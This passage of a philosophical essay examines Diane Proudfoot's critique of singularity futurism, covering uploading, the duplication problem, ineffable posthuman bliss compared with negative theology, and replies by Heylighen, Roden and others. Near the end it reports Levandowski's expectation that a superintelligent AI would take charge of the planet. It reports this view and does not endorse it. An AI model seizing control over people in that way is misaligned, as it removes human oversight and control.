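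Proudfoot finds gaps in the reasoning behind these replacements. Tipler says that the soul is immaterial because it is a program and not a substance. But a program is abstract, like a proposition or a recipe, not made of some immaterial stuff. Tipler therefore gives someone who believes in such stuff no reason to give up the older idea of the soul. Moravec says that simulated people would be as real as we are, because to them the simulation is reality. This assumes that there is somebody in the simulation to whom anything could seem real, which is the point in dispute. Simulating a storm makes nothing wet, and Moravec has to explain why simulating a person would produce a person.

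### God's light and the bliss of heaven

Proudfoot draws two parallels between how futurists and medieval theologians treat things that are hard to describe. The shorter one, a few lines at the start, concerns God. Proudfoot compares Kurzweil's remark about squinting at the singularity, as at the sun, with a passage from the *Proslogion*, a meditation addressed to God by Anselm (1033–1109), a monk and later archbishop of Canterbury. Anselm says the light in which God dwells is too bright for him to look into directly, and that the eye of his soul "cannot bear to turn towards it for too long".

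Proudfoot says only that Anselm wrote "in similar terms", and she builds no argument on it. Both men describe something so bright that it hurts to look at, but neither says in these lines that it is beyond words. She raises ineffability separately, when discussing the God whom Kurzweil thought our finite language could not fully express. She remarks that techno-supernaturalism will have room even for ineffability.

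The second parallel, near the end, matters much more to Proudfoot's argument and concerns the happiness of the life to come. In "Letter from Utopia", Bostrom's posthuman promises "surpassing bliss" but calls it too great for human words. Proudfoot finds this exactly like traditional religion. Maimonides promised a final bliss that nothing would interrupt or diminish, but he also wrote that nobody alive could clearly comprehend it. He explained that in this life "we only have knowledge of physical pleasure", and that no bodily pleasure compares with what the soul will enjoy.

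The Maimonides passage comes from the *Mishneh Torah*, the code of Jewish law he completed around 1178, not from the *Guide for the Perplexed*, where he set out his negative theology. In the *Guide*, he argues that God is hard to describe because God has no parts and resembles nothing else. In the *Mishneh Torah*, he attributes the difficulty of describing heaven to a human limit, since we have bodies and know only what bodies enjoy.

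Proudfoot does not compare the futurists' claims to apophatic theology, which speaks of God by denials, although it is easy to credit her with the comparison. She uses neither the word "apophatic" nor the phrase "indescribability doctrine", a convenient label for the claim that present humans cannot describe or understand posthuman life or the world after the singularity. Neither term appears in her later articles and blog posts on the subject.

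Her argument from the second parallel has five steps:

1. Futurists forecast that posthumans will feel a bliss greater than any human can feel.
2. When they try to say what this bliss is, they answer that human words do not fit it and human imagination cannot reach it.
3. If so, only posthumans can understand posthuman life.
4. A forecast that its audience cannot understand tells them very little, so the futurists' account of the future is "mere handwaving, with little substantive content".
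5. Anyone who looks forward to this bliss is therefore trusting the person who promises it, as believers do.

Finally, Proudfoot cites the Catechism of the Catholic Church, in which the Church openly acknowledges that the resurrection of the dead exceeds our understanding and is "accessible only to faith". Tipler, by contrast, wrote that his theory made no appeal to faith anywhere.

Proudfoot's conclusion is conditional, and it applies only to promises about how posthuman life will feel, not to forecasts that anyone can understand and check. Kurzweil's prediction that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 may be wrong, but it isn't handwaving. Proudfoot herself treats the promise of survival as clear enough to produce contradictions, which a promise without content could not do.

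Proudfoot also gives a reason to doubt the promised bliss even if futurists could describe it. Kurzweil expects uploads to have far deeper and richer experiences, but greater abilities would only make such experiences possible, not guarantee them. A greater mind might also feel greater despair, see more clearly that its life has no meaning, or get bored. Moravec answers that a person made of software could edit the program to delay boredom, but this raises the question of whether the edited person would still be the same person.

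### One person in two places

Kurzweil, Moravec and Tipler can promise people survival only if uploading preserves the person. They rely on patternism, which Proudfoot defines as the view that a human being A and a later upload B are the same person if and only if A's brain and B have the same pattern.

She also doubts the forecasts of intelligent machines. Bostrom had reasoned that if computers double in speed every two years, machines would think more than a hundred times faster than humans within fourteen years of reaching human level. Proudfoot replies that Moore's law is about chips, and that faster chips need not mean faster thinking. In *AI's New Promise*, an article for *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Proudfoot and Copeland (2012) wrote that search engines and voice recognition were "a very long way" from human-level AI. That judgement now looks wrong, but her argument about survival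 does not depend on it, because even a correct forecast of machine intelligence would not show that a person can become a machine.

Patternism is hard to test until somebody says which pattern matters. It could be the arrangement of atoms, the connections between neurons, or any computations the brain performs. Moravec illustrates his view with a machine that copies atoms, while Kurzweil speaks of biology in some places and of memories and skills in others. When Kurzweil says that a copy will be conscious if it is as detailed "as necessary", he promises a theory without giving one. Proudfoot and Copeland note that nobody knows which details of a brain matter.

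Futurists usually defend patternism by arguing that the body replaces its atoms over the years, so only the pattern persists. Proudfoot answers that a body can remain the same body while its parts change, though this leaves open whether we need that body to survive. She also mentions philosophers who think that only something with a body can have a mind, and others who think that a perfect working copy of a brain might feel nothing, in which case an upload could not feel the "surpassing bliss" it was promised.

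Her main objection is known as the duplication problem. Suppose that A dies and a technician starts two identical uploads, B and C. Both have A's pattern, so patternism gives two results:

A = B

A = C

If A is the same person as B, and A is also the same person as C, then B and C are the same person:

B = C

But B and C can lead separate lives. Proudfoot and Copeland imagine that one upload sells life insurance in Slough, England, to people who cannot afford uploading, while the other has become a world-famous astrologer in an Indian ashram. If both are you, then you are living two different lives in Slough and India at once. If neither is you, you did not survive. We cannot choose one over the other, because they had the same claim to be you when they started. Proudfoot and Copeland also describe a simpler case, in which the company mistakenly starts your upload while you are still alive.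 You ring up to complain and demand that the company delete it, so it seems clear that the upload is someone else. It is then hard to see why your death should turn it into you.

One futurist reply is to ban second copies, but Moravec wants many copies as protection against accidents. A ban would also leave the logical problem unsolved, because whether an upload is you should not depend on whether a technician makes another copy.

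Moravec accepts that B and C are both A. He treats a person as a type that can have several examples, as a novel can have many copies. He adds that the copies become different people as they collect different memories. But if B and C each remain the same person as they change, then the later B and the later C must still be the same person, which he denies.

The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that survival doesn't require identity, so A can survive as both B and C without being identical to either. Parfit thought this about as good as ordinary survival, though someone who buys an upload to avoid dying may feel cheated. Bostrom allows that a posthuman may be too different to be the person it came from, but says we should still create posthumans because we can value things other than ourselves. This avoids the contradiction but gives up the promise of resurrection.

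Proudfoot offers futurists another way to avoid contradiction, which her colleague Jack Copeland suggested. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to any degree between 0 and 1, rather than only true or false. "A is B" and "A is C" could then each be true to degree 0.5 while "B is C" is completely false, without contradiction. But it is hard to explain what these degrees mean, for example to a patient who asks whether she will wake up after the scan and is told that it is half true.

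The philosopher Gareth Evans published another argument against fuzzy identity in 1978. He argued that if it is indeterminate whether A is B, then B has the property of being indeterminately identical to A. A lacks this property, because A is definitely A. Since A and B differ in a property, they must be two different things, so their identity was not indeterminate.

A similar problem arises when a single upload changes over time. Tipler thinks that a person survives a change if the new pattern is sufficiently close to the old one. Suppose we set an arbitrary limit of 5%, and an upload changes by 4% on Monday and another 4% on Tuesday. It survives each change, so it should still be the person it was on Sunday night. Yet its pattern now differs from Sunday's by about 8%, so by Tipler's test it is a different person. If futurists instead require the pattern to stay exactly the same, an upload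 dies whenever it learns something. Moravec accepts that uploads would die bit by bit and doesn't find this so terrible, since he thinks nobody would want to keep a child's mind for a lifetime.

Proudfoot says in a footnote that theories which tie a person to a body face a similar puzzle, because a surgeon might someday divide a brain and put the halves into two bodies. The puzzles therefore do not show that patternism is worse than every rival. She compares them to the problem of evil in traditional religion, saying that they may have a solution but "the believer needs a very good answer".

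### Kurzweil's faith in patterns

Kurzweil knows about the duplication problem. He writes that a copy of him made during his lifetime would not be him, even if it acted just like him and even if someone then destroyed the original. If that is right, patternism is false. But he then writes, "Despite these dilemmas my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what seems false to our understanding.

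Kurzweil treats consciousness in a similar way. He proposes to check an upload with a version of Turing's test, in which a judge tries to tell the upload from the original person. Proudfoot and Copeland reply that a good actor could study Kurzweil for ten years, have himself uploaded and pass the test. Kurzweil admits that no objective test can show that anything is conscious, but he would still accept that an upload is conscious if it seems so. He calls this a philosophical position, not a scientific one. Here Proudfoot quotes Martin Luther, who said that a believer should not care whether a doctrine agrees with reason.

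The comparison with Luther is somewhat unfair. Kurzweil sets out the difficulties himself, and philosophers often keep a theory with known problems because the alternatives have problems too. But his own description of his position supports Proudfoot's argument. If the survival of an upload is a matter of personal philosophy, then the promise of immortality is not a result of computer science, however good the graphs of computing power are.

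### What superintelligences would want

Futurists who expect machines to resurrect the dead also have to explain why the machines would do it. Tipler thought the machines would need total knowledge to survive, and would therefore have to simulate everyone who ever lived. He also thought they would feel obliged to us as their distant ancestors, because he believed the duty to honour one's parents binds everyone, including machines. Moravec thought an occasional passing interest would be reason enough.

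Proudfoot sees no good reason to believe any of this. People get by without knowing how their remote ancestors behaved, and they show little gratitude to apes. We might matter to a superintelligence about as much as millipedes matter to us. If the machines wanted total knowledge, they would simulate the worst things that ever happened to anyone as well as the pleasant worlds Tipler had in mind. They would also have to work out which past was the real one, although the surviving traces would fit indefinitely many. She concludes that futurists give human motives to machines just as believers give them to gods. Moravec himself supplies the best evidence for this, since he expected even uploaded humans to become "very unhuman disembodied superminds".

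If we cannot guess what superintelligences would want, we also cannot be confident that they would ignore us. But Proudfoot only has to show that the promise of resurrection lacks support, and this uncertainty is enough to show that.

### Terror management

Philosophers have long suspected that people believe in an afterlife because they are afraid. David Hume said that people acknowledge invisible powers because they are anxious about their future, and Sigmund Freud thought that gods help people drive out the terrors of nature. In the 1980s, psychologists developed the idea into terror management theory, which holds that people want to live but know they will die, and that this would terrify them without beliefs to protect them. Proudfoot suggests that the singularity can be seen as a new therapy for this fear, one based on neuroscience and AI instead of revelation.

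The experiments behind the theory have replicated poorly since she wrote. In a typical one, psychologists ask some participants to write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless. They then measure whether the first group defends its culture more strongly, for example by being more patriotic. The first such study, in 1989, had only 32 participants. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no effect on patriotism, first in 101 people in Norway and then in 784 people in the United States.

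A larger project, Many Labs 4, tested whether the effect depends on expertise. Some laboratories took advice from the original researchers, and others worked out the procedure themselves. The Center for Open Science reports that neither group reproduced the effect, and that the project found little or no evidence that reminders of death make people defend their worldview.

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested an earlier step in the theory with about 3,400 people in 22 laboratories across 11 countries. Participants wrote about death or dental pain and then did a word puzzle, either at once or after reading an article about a renovated hotel. In one kind of puzzle they filled in missing letters, so "COFF" followed by two blanks could become "coffee" or "coffin". People who had written about death produced more words connected with it. The effect was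 stronger without the delay, although many supporters of the theory had expected the reverse. The experiment shows that writing about death can make people think about it, but it did not test whether they then cling to their beliefs.

The published literature as a whole looks somewhat better for the theory. *Managing the terror of publication bias* examined 860 published studies using a p-curve, which tests whether very strong results outnumber those that only just reach significance, as they should when an effect is real. The researchers concluded that some of the effects are real. However, Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a blog post about the later version of this review, suggested that it might be the end of the theory. Large replications with a plan fixed in advance deserve more weight here, because journals tend to publish successes rather than failures.

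Proudfoot's explanation therefore has less experimental support than it seemed to have in 2012. The replications cast doubt on a specific mechanism, by which a passing reminder of death strengthens people's attachment to their culture. It is still easy to believe, without experiments, that some futurists are afraid of dying. Kurzweil calls death a tragedy and has sold his own range of longevity products.

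Proudfoot also says that techno-supernaturalism is no better than traditional religion at managing terror, because its promises still rest on faith and lack a worked-out account of survival. She advises readers to keep paying for their life insurance. Her argument concerns whether the comfort is justified. People may still feel comforted, since plenty have faced death calmly without a theory of personal identity.

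Proudfoot concedes in a footnote that explaining the singularity hypothesis as a therapy does not falsify it, just as explaining religion that way does not falsify its claims. People can believe something true because they are afraid. Her other arguments do not refute the hypothesis either. Machines could design better machines until they far surpassed us, as Good expected, even if no human ever survived inside a machine.

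### Heylighen's reply

Eden and colleagues printed a short reply by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen directly after Proudfoot's chapter. Heylighen enjoyed the chapter and agreed with most of its conclusions. Proudfoot had described similarities between futurism and religion. Heylighen went further and thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the futurists. In his view, even a firm atheist cannot escape the influence of an idea as widespread as the afterlife, and may try to weaken religion's appeal by giving the idea a scientific form. He did not support this with evidence about what Moravec or Bostrom had read.

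He objected to Proudfoot's method, which he called "analytic nitpicking". By this he meant drawing fine distinctions between possible meanings of a word and then showing that each leads to a contradiction. Scientists ignore such distinctions, he said, because nothing they can observe depends on them. He argued that personal identity is vague and changes with time and context, so it need not obey the rule that if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Fuzzy logic does not help, in his view, because it still works with fixed, if blurred, distinctions.

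Heylighen preferred to explain identity by continuity. His knowledge, his feelings and nearly all his atoms had changed since he was a child, but at every moment in between there had been a recognisable Francis Heylighen, distinct from the rest of the world. A person recreated by a machine decades after death would lack this continuity, as well as the original's body and surroundings. Heylighen thought Proudfoot had mentioned the body and surroundings only in passing and should have made them central. He accepted that a kind of technological immortality might be possible. If doctors replaced the parts of his body one at a time with electronic ones, and he could still sense the world and act in it, he thought he would go on existing.

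Heylighen is right that we use vague concepts every day without harm. Nobody has to decide at which hair a man becomes bald. But if a clinic offers to scan your brain in a way that destroys it, you have to decide whether the upload will be you, because that determines whether the scan would treat you or kill you. Continuity doesn't remove the duplication problem either. Engineers who replaced someone's parts one by one could reassemble the old parts, and there would again be two candidates for being that person. Still, neither Heylighen nor Proudfoot believes the central promise, that machines will bring back the dead. He objected to her treatment of identity, not to her complaint about indescribable bliss.

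### A heaven with more detail

In a 2014 blog post, *Diane Proudfoot on “What is Philosophy of Religion?”*, Proudfoot called belief in a coming singularity a "quasi-religion" and welcomed it as an exciting new subject for philosophers. She thought people who had grown up with computers found immortality in software easier to believe in than a soul without a body. In *Diane Proudfoot on “What Norms or Values Define Excellent Philosophy of Religion?”*, she described the idea as daring, but no more so than what religions teach.

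*Heavenly Computation* (Proudfoot, 2016) is a long review of a book about digital afterlives by the philosopher Eric Steinhart, one of the editors of *Singularity Hypotheses*. The book gave Proudfoot a fuller account of the future to which she could apply her argument. Steinhart describes the next life rather than calling it beyond words. In his simulated world, uploaded people are healthy and young, enjoy good food and wine, and find the smell of their lovers exciting. After that, ever better gods, who are themselves computing machines, give each of us new lives in ever richer universes. He avoids the duplication problem by dropping identity over time. On his account, the people who live these lives will not be you but your counterparts, who resemble you and develop out of your program.

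Proudfoot could not call this handwaving, so she objected to what Steinhart described. Some of his future humans have infinite powers, and she doubted that they would resemble her closely enough to count as her counterparts. She wrote that one of them would be no more an improved version of her than her iPhone is an improved string telephone. Steinhart also argues that whoever builds such worlds must be kind, because only a stable and virtuous society could develop the technology. But his gods live cut off from one another, so they have no society to make them virtuous.

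Proudfoot's last objection concerns happiness. Bostrom's posthuman promises bliss but cannot say what it is. Steinhart says much more about his heaven. He measures the value of a universe by its complexity, and he accepts that the best universes will therefore contain the most suffering and evil. Proudfoot replies that if he is right, perhaps one should hope for extinction.

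## Whether the parallel with negative theology holds

In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot compared futurists with Anselm on the light of God and, at greater length, with Maimonides on the life to come. Other readers have likened the singularity itself to an incomprehensible God. The comparison with the life to come holds fairly well, but the one with the God of negative theology mostly fails, because futurists and negative theologians give different reasons why language cannot describe their subjects.

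### Where the limit lies

However much a listener's mind improved, the listener would never understand a description of the God of Maimonides. This God has no parts and resembles nothing else, so greater intelligence would bring the listener no closer to a definition. The limit is permanent because it comes from what God is.

The limit on describing posthuman life can be overcome. Bostrom's posthuman understands its own bliss, and so would a human whose brain had changed in the right way. Kurzweil also expects the limit to be overcome. In *Transhumanism: A Religion without Religion*, a dissertation at York University in Canada, Sherbert (2024) points out that Kurzweil stresses the word "currently" in the phrase "currently limited framework".

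Vinge's horizon moves ahead as people approach it, so improved minds would presumably find new things they could not grasp. There would always be a limit, but no particular thing would stay beyond it forever, just as a child who cannot follow algebra at six may follow it at fourteen and then get stuck on calculus.

Some Christian theologians also thought the limit on knowing God would partly lift. Thomas Aquinas, who knew Dionysius's writings well, taught that the blessed in heaven will see God's essence, but no created mind will ever fully comprehend it.

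Maimonides's writing about heaven is much closer to futurist writing than his negative theology is. He thinks we can't understand heaven because of our own limits, as Bostrom does of posthuman life, and that those limits will disappear when we leave the body behind.

Even here, the futurists' promise differs in that evidence could one day support it. Futurists can imagine people changing gradually and reporting to everyone else as they go, whereas Maimonides does not expect souls to return from the world to come and tell the living what it is like.

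### The trouble with promising bliss

Negative theologians are also more consistent than futurists about what they refuse to say. Dionysius denies that God is goodness, and then sets aside the denial as well. Bostrom's posthuman says that human words for happiness do not fit its life, but still describes beauty, joy and how good everything feels. A strict negative theologian would have to reject these descriptions, along with Bostrom's claim in another essay that posthumans could find virtually inexhaustible sources of meaning in creative and intellectual work, and Kurzweil's promise of a life that is "truly meaningful".

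A futurist could try to be stricter and describe posthumans only by denials, saying that they never fall ill, feel pain or get bored. These denials are clear and together sound attractive, but they are also true of a stone. They can rule out particular evils without telling us whether anything good is left. Maimonides can accept this when he writes about God, because he is not asking anyone to become God. But Bostrom's posthuman begs its readers to bring it into existence, so it has to offer them something good.

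This leaves the futurist with a dilemma about the word "bliss":

1. Suppose the word has its ordinary sense. Then we can describe the promised state, at least roughly, and ask the usual questions about it. Does it wear off? Does it depend on believing things that are false? Would someone in this state still care about their children?
2. Suppose the word has some other sense, which no human can grasp. Then the promise gives us no reason to want what it offers. Replace "bliss" with an invented word, so that posthumans feel "surpassing glorp". Nobody would let a clinic scan and destroy their brain for the sake of glorp. The sentence was attractive only because we were still hearing the old word.

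Proudfoot supplies material for both halves of the dilemma, though she does not set out the argument as one. When she worries about boredom and despair, she treats the promised happiness as something we can understand and question. Her charge of handwaving applies when the futurist retreats to a happiness that only posthumans can understand.

Maimonides has the same problem with heaven, but he can tell people to trust the promise because they trust the God who made it. Tipler cannot say this, because he claimed to make no appeal to faith.

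### More of the same, or something else

There may be a third option, because a word can apply to something new in a sense close to the old one. Aquinas thought that "good" has related but not identical meanings when we apply it to God and to a person. Futurists have an easier case than Aquinas, because posthumans would descend from us and fall on the same scales as we do.

The phrase "far better than the best day of your life" tells us something even if we cannot imagine the details, and this is a good answer to the charge that talk of posthuman happiness has no content. Similarly, someone whose worst pain has been toothache can understand a doctor's warning that kidney stones are much worse. They do not know how kidney stones feel, but the warning still gives them a good reason to drink more water.

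We can explain posthuman happiness by extrapolating from our own only if it is a greater amount of something we already have. Bostrom's posthuman denies this when it says that what it has is "not more of what you have". Bostrom wanted to make the promise sound greater, but in doing so he gave up the best way to explain it.

Even a futurist who drops that line has to be careful about how far to extend the comparison. A bath at 38°C is more pleasant than one at 20°C, but a bath at 60°C would scald. We know this from experience with baths, but nobody has experience of having a mind many times larger than a human one.

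Vinge suggested that minds with very rich connections between them might have no lasting self. Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2012) develops this idea using the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's argument that our sense of being someone depends on having our senses and limbs joined in one body. A swarm of many moving parts might have experiences that belong to no one in particular. It might be unable to think of itself as having a life that goes well or badly, so it is hard to know what "happier than you" would mean for it.

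### Choosing to become a vampire

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied choices in which people cannot know beforehand what they are choosing. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), a summary of her book, begins with Dracula offering to turn you into a vampire. You have prepared by talking to vampires, who are charming and all recommend it. A friend who accepted the offer tells you it only makes sense once you have become one. You know as much as any human can, but you still do not know what it is like to be a vampire.

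Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives tasting durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit, for the first time as an example of the first condition. Tasting a fruit rarely meets the second. Paul thinks that having a child can meet both. She calls being a parent indescribable, and compares describing it with describing the sky to someone who has never seen colour.

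Her work helps the futurists in one respect. Parents who say they cannot describe what being a parent is like still know something definite that people without children do not. So Proudfoot would be going too far if she meant that words the audience cannot fully understand must be empty.

But Paul adds that she does not mean parenthood is indescribably wonderful. Most parents find it joyful as well as costly and difficult, and for some it is sadly not what they expected. An experience can be both indescribable and bad. Bostrom's posthuman claims that its life is both beyond our words and extremely good, but the first claim does not support the second.

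The evidence that parenthood is good comes from watching parents and asking them. Gaining a new sense is a closer comparison with posthuman life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses this case because surgery can now make it possible for some people. A deaf person considering an implant can at least ask people who have one, but someone considering becoming posthuman has nobody to ask.

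If posthumans existed, we would have to treat what they told us with some caution. Paul points out that Dracula's bite may have twisted what the vampires want, so that they sincerely recommend a life they would once have hated. The problem is worse for people made of software, because if they could set themselves to be pleased, they would report being pleased whatever their lives were like. Moravec expected them to edit their own programs to put off boredom.

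Paul concludes that people face a problem when they try to make such choices by imagining how their new life would feel. In her book she suggests that they can choose instead out of a wish to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. A curious person could become a posthuman for this reason without any promise of bliss, but the same reason would apply equally well to becoming a vampire.

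### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* extends his earlier point about chess. He asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. A weak player asked to guess either man's next move would name the best move they could find, so the guess would be the same for both. The belief still has content, because the weak player expects the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov.

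In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor does not know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but can confidently predict where the car will end up, because they know where the friend is trying to go and trust the friend's ability to get there.

The same reasoning lets us predict some things about minds far beyond ours. If posthumans want to live for a long time and are extremely good at getting what they want, they will probably live for a long time, even if we could never understand their medicine. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this to the chess program AlphaZero, which it calls "godlike" because it plays moves that the cleverest humans cannot understand. This plain sense of "godlike" still allows predictions, and the post's author would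 bet their life savings that AlphaZero would win a hundred games before all the world's grandmasters, working together, won one.

How much we can predict also depends on the subject. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky 2015) notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do in a game, but knows that it will not knock the board over. A being could therefore be beyond us in some matters and predictable in others. Negative theologians do not make this distinction about God.

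Whether the chess example helps with bliss depends on what "bliss" means. If posthumans are very capable and want to be happy in the ordinary sense, it is reasonable to expect them to manage it. We would still need to know that they want this, and Proudfoot gives good reasons to doubt that we can guess what superintelligences want. But if "bliss" has a sense that no human can grasp, the example no longer helps, because it relies on our being able to tell a win from a loss. Similarly, if someone told you that Kasparov would win a game whose rules nobody could explain to you, you might well believe them without knowing what winning meant.

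### Roden on meeting or making posthumans

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University in Britain, published his chapter in the same collection as Proudfoot's. He starts from a difficulty he calls the posthuman impasse. If our technology might produce posthumans, it would be irresponsible not to consider whether that would be good or bad. But posthumans might be so different from us that we could not judge their lives at all.

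Roden considers a possible solution that he calls the "apophatic method", after negative theology. If humans have an essence, a set of properties that every human must have, we could describe each possible kind of posthuman by the property it had lost and ask how bad the loss was. For example, if being human requires the ability to make moral choices, one kind of posthuman would lack that ability, and we can already understand why this would be a loss.

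He rejects the method because he doubts that humans have an essence. Biologists can explain how species arise and separate without assuming that each species has an essence. The method is also less like negative theology than its name suggests. A person who loses a property suffers a privation, as when someone goes blind, but Dionysius did not think that God had lost anything.

Roden uses membership of a network, which he calls the Wide Human, in place of an essence. The network includes people and everything that both depends on it and contributes to it, such as farm animals, mobile phones and toothbrushes. He defines a posthuman as something that came from this network and can function outside it because of technological change, or a descendant of such a thing. He compares leaving the network to an animal going feral, and calls his claim the disconnection thesis.

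Roden's definition of a posthuman does not specify what posthumans would be like. Bostrom, by contrast, defines a posthuman as having at least one central capacity, such as health or intelligence, that greatly exceeds what any present human can reach without new technology. Roden omits this requirement because posthumans might gain abilities for which we have no concept and lose others that we value. He mentions the Borg in *Star Trek*, who are powerful as a group because each member has lost the ability to think and act alone.

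Roden thinks nobody could work out the important features of posthumans in advance. Those features would emerge from a long process, and we could learn the result only by letting the process run. He compares us to people in the nineteenth century, who could not have guessed that computer programming would one day depend on the work of the logicians George Boole and Gottlob Frege. In his view, we could evaluate posthumans only by meeting them, making them or becoming them.

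If Roden is right, Bostrom's promise has a more serious problem than Proudfoot thought, because whether posthumans will be happy is the kind of fact that Roden says we cannot know beforehand. Even if "happy" has its ordinary meaning and we understand the forecast, we would still have no grounds for it. The same is true of confident forecasts that posthumans will be miserable.

Yet Roden does not think that posthumans would be beyond understanding in principle, because people extend their minds with tools, and the technology that made posthumans might also make go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways. In an earlier summary of the argument, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he allowed that posthumans would be interpretable in principle but "not necessarily by us". He also mentions Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which "applied theologians"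 study godlike posthumans from observatories at the edge of the galaxy. Maimonides, by contrast, held that observation could not reveal God's essence.

A mind can have limits without having an essence, and Roden overlooks this in part of his argument. He says that if humans have no essence, an inability to understand posthumans cannot be part of their essence. That is true, but on his view dogs have no essence either, and they cannot understand mortgages. Perhaps engineers could alter a dog until it understood them, but dogs as they are now still could not.

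Roden also concludes that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming posthuman, because we need to understand them and have no other way to do it. In the earlier summary, he preferred becoming posthuman to watching, because people who changed themselves might have some control over the result. But the need to understand posthumans is not a reason to become one, just as wanting to know what is in an unlabelled bottle is not a reason to drink it.

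Roden answers the worry about danger by criticising the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to do something risky. He is right that a version strict enough to ban everything with uncertain long-term effects would ban almost any decision about technology, including the decision to give one up. A milder version requires some evidence of harm before anyone takes precautions, and he thinks this evidence would appear only when a disconnection was already close. A cautious reader could take that as a reason to stay further away from one.

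### The singularity as an "event"

Sherbert compares the singularity with an incomprehensible God more directly than Proudfoot does. He notes that Vinge ends his lecture with Dyson's remark about God and comprehension, and pairs it with a verse from the Book of Job, which says that God is beyond our understanding and that nobody can find out the number of his years. This verse suits the futurists better than Maimonides would, because it still gives God a number of years, even if that number is too large to discover.

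Sherbert then argues that Kurzweil contradicts himself. A singularity is by definition something nobody can comprehend, he says, but Kurzweil claims to know when it will come and what it will bring. He adds that Kurzweil, by describing evolution as moving towards God, unknowingly implies that our future is as incomprehensible as God.

The first argument depends too much on the word "singularity". Mathematicians understand many singularities very well. For example, they can say exactly where the function 1/*x* has no value and how fast it grows nearby. Even if the word does mean something incomprehensible, Kurzweil can keep his forecast and choose another name for what he expects. The second argument is weaker still. Kurzweil compares evolution with God in respect of knowledge, beauty and love, which does not imply that they are alike in every way.

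Sherbert's deeper reason comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. For Derrida, an event in the full sense is something that nobody could have anticipated, and what makes it unique can never be known. Words fit many cases, so any account of an event leaves out its uniqueness. Sherbert's example is the sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912. People have told the story countless times, but no telling makes that night present again.

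This is a real claim of ineffability, and unlike Bostrom's, it does not depend on the limits of present human brains. But it applies to every event, including ordinary ones, so it is not evidence that the singularity is especially like God. This kind of ineffability also did not prevent people from learning that the *Titanic* carried too few lifeboats, which they could have worked out before the ship sailed.

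Sherbert has a better case when he objects to Kurzweil's certainty. Kurzweil writes that the singularity "will take place", and Sherbert thinks such confidence about an unknown future contains an element of faith. That objection would be just as strong even if everything in the forecast were easy to describe.

### One forecast in five parts

A forecast of the singularity usually contains several claims, which it helps to consider separately. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, proposed a way of breaking up predictions about AI and used Kurzweil's as one of their test cases. The table below divides a forecast like Kurzweil's differently, by how far each part is beyond us, on the three-step scale of unpredictable, incomprehensible to us and indescribable. The last row adds Bostrom's bliss.

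| Part | What the forecaster says | Place on the scale | Does Proudfoot's objection reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A computer will match the brain's capacity by 2010 | Unpredictable at most | No |
| Date | Human-level AI will arrive by 2029 and the singularity around 2045 | Unpredictable | No |
| Machine ability | Machines will pass Turing's test and later far surpass us | Results unpredictable, methods perhaps incomprehensible to us | No, if the forecaster names a test |
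| Social effect | People will be mostly non-biological by the 2030s, and history will "rupture" | Mostly unpredictable, partly incomprehensible to us | Only where "rupture" is all we learn |
| Inner experience | Posthumans will have bliss and a truly meaningful life | Incomprehensible to us | Yes, if the words lose their ordinary sense |

Kurzweil's hardware forecast is clear enough to check. The fastest supercomputer passed his estimate of the brain's capacity in 2011, a year later than he predicted. Critics who dispute that estimate may be right, but they understand what he is claiming.

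Predicted dates are just as easy to understand. Proudfoot reports that Tipler expected human-level AI by 2030, and that Goertzel thought a coordinated effort could bring the singularity by about 2016. They disagreed about the timing but understood each other's claims.

Machine ability is a harder case, because a machine may reach a result by a method that nobody can follow. But people can still check the result, as with AlphaZero, if somebody says beforehand what would count as success.

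The social effects are partly beyond human understanding and partly describable. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Roden discusses, programs trade with one another in a system called Economics 2.0, which is too fast for anyone with a human kind of consciousness to take part in. Humans could not follow the trading, but they could notice its effects, since the system grinds up inhabited planets for raw material. A forecaster can describe effects of this size in ordinary words, which tells us much more than saying only that there will be a rupture in human history.

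Proudfoot's objection applies to claims about inner experience, though not equally to every writer. Bostrom's posthuman says that our words do not fit, so it can be accused of handwaving. Kurzweil mostly uses ordinary words, so we can question his claims. He expects the depth and richness of our experiences to grow "ultimately by factors of trillions". Unlike a computer's speed, richness of experience has no unit, so it is unclear what he is multiplying.

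None of the five parts is strictly indescribable, because posthumans are supposed to understand even the bliss. The first four parts could also come true without the fifth. Machines could match the brain, arrive on schedule, outdo us at everything and change society beyond recognition, and people who uploaded themselves might still be bored or feel nothing.

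## Religious language about AI in companies, churches and scholarship (2017–2026)

The futurists whom Proudfoot criticised in 2012 were mostly authors and academics. By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were discussing the singularity on podcasts and at product launches, and a pope had written an encyclical about AI. Religious words about AI had become common, but their meanings varied. A few believers think a machine will deserve worship. Many more people use religious words as figures of speech, and critics apply them to people who would reject the description.

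### Way of the Future

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future in California in 2015, though the public did not learn of it until 2017. Its stated purpose was to promote the realisation of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Levandowski told *Wired* in 2017 that he meant something perhaps a billion times smarter than the smartest human, not a god who makes lightning or hurricanes, and asked what else one would call it. He expected such a machine to take charge of the planet, as humans had because they were smarter than other animals, and he wanted the handover to be peaceful.

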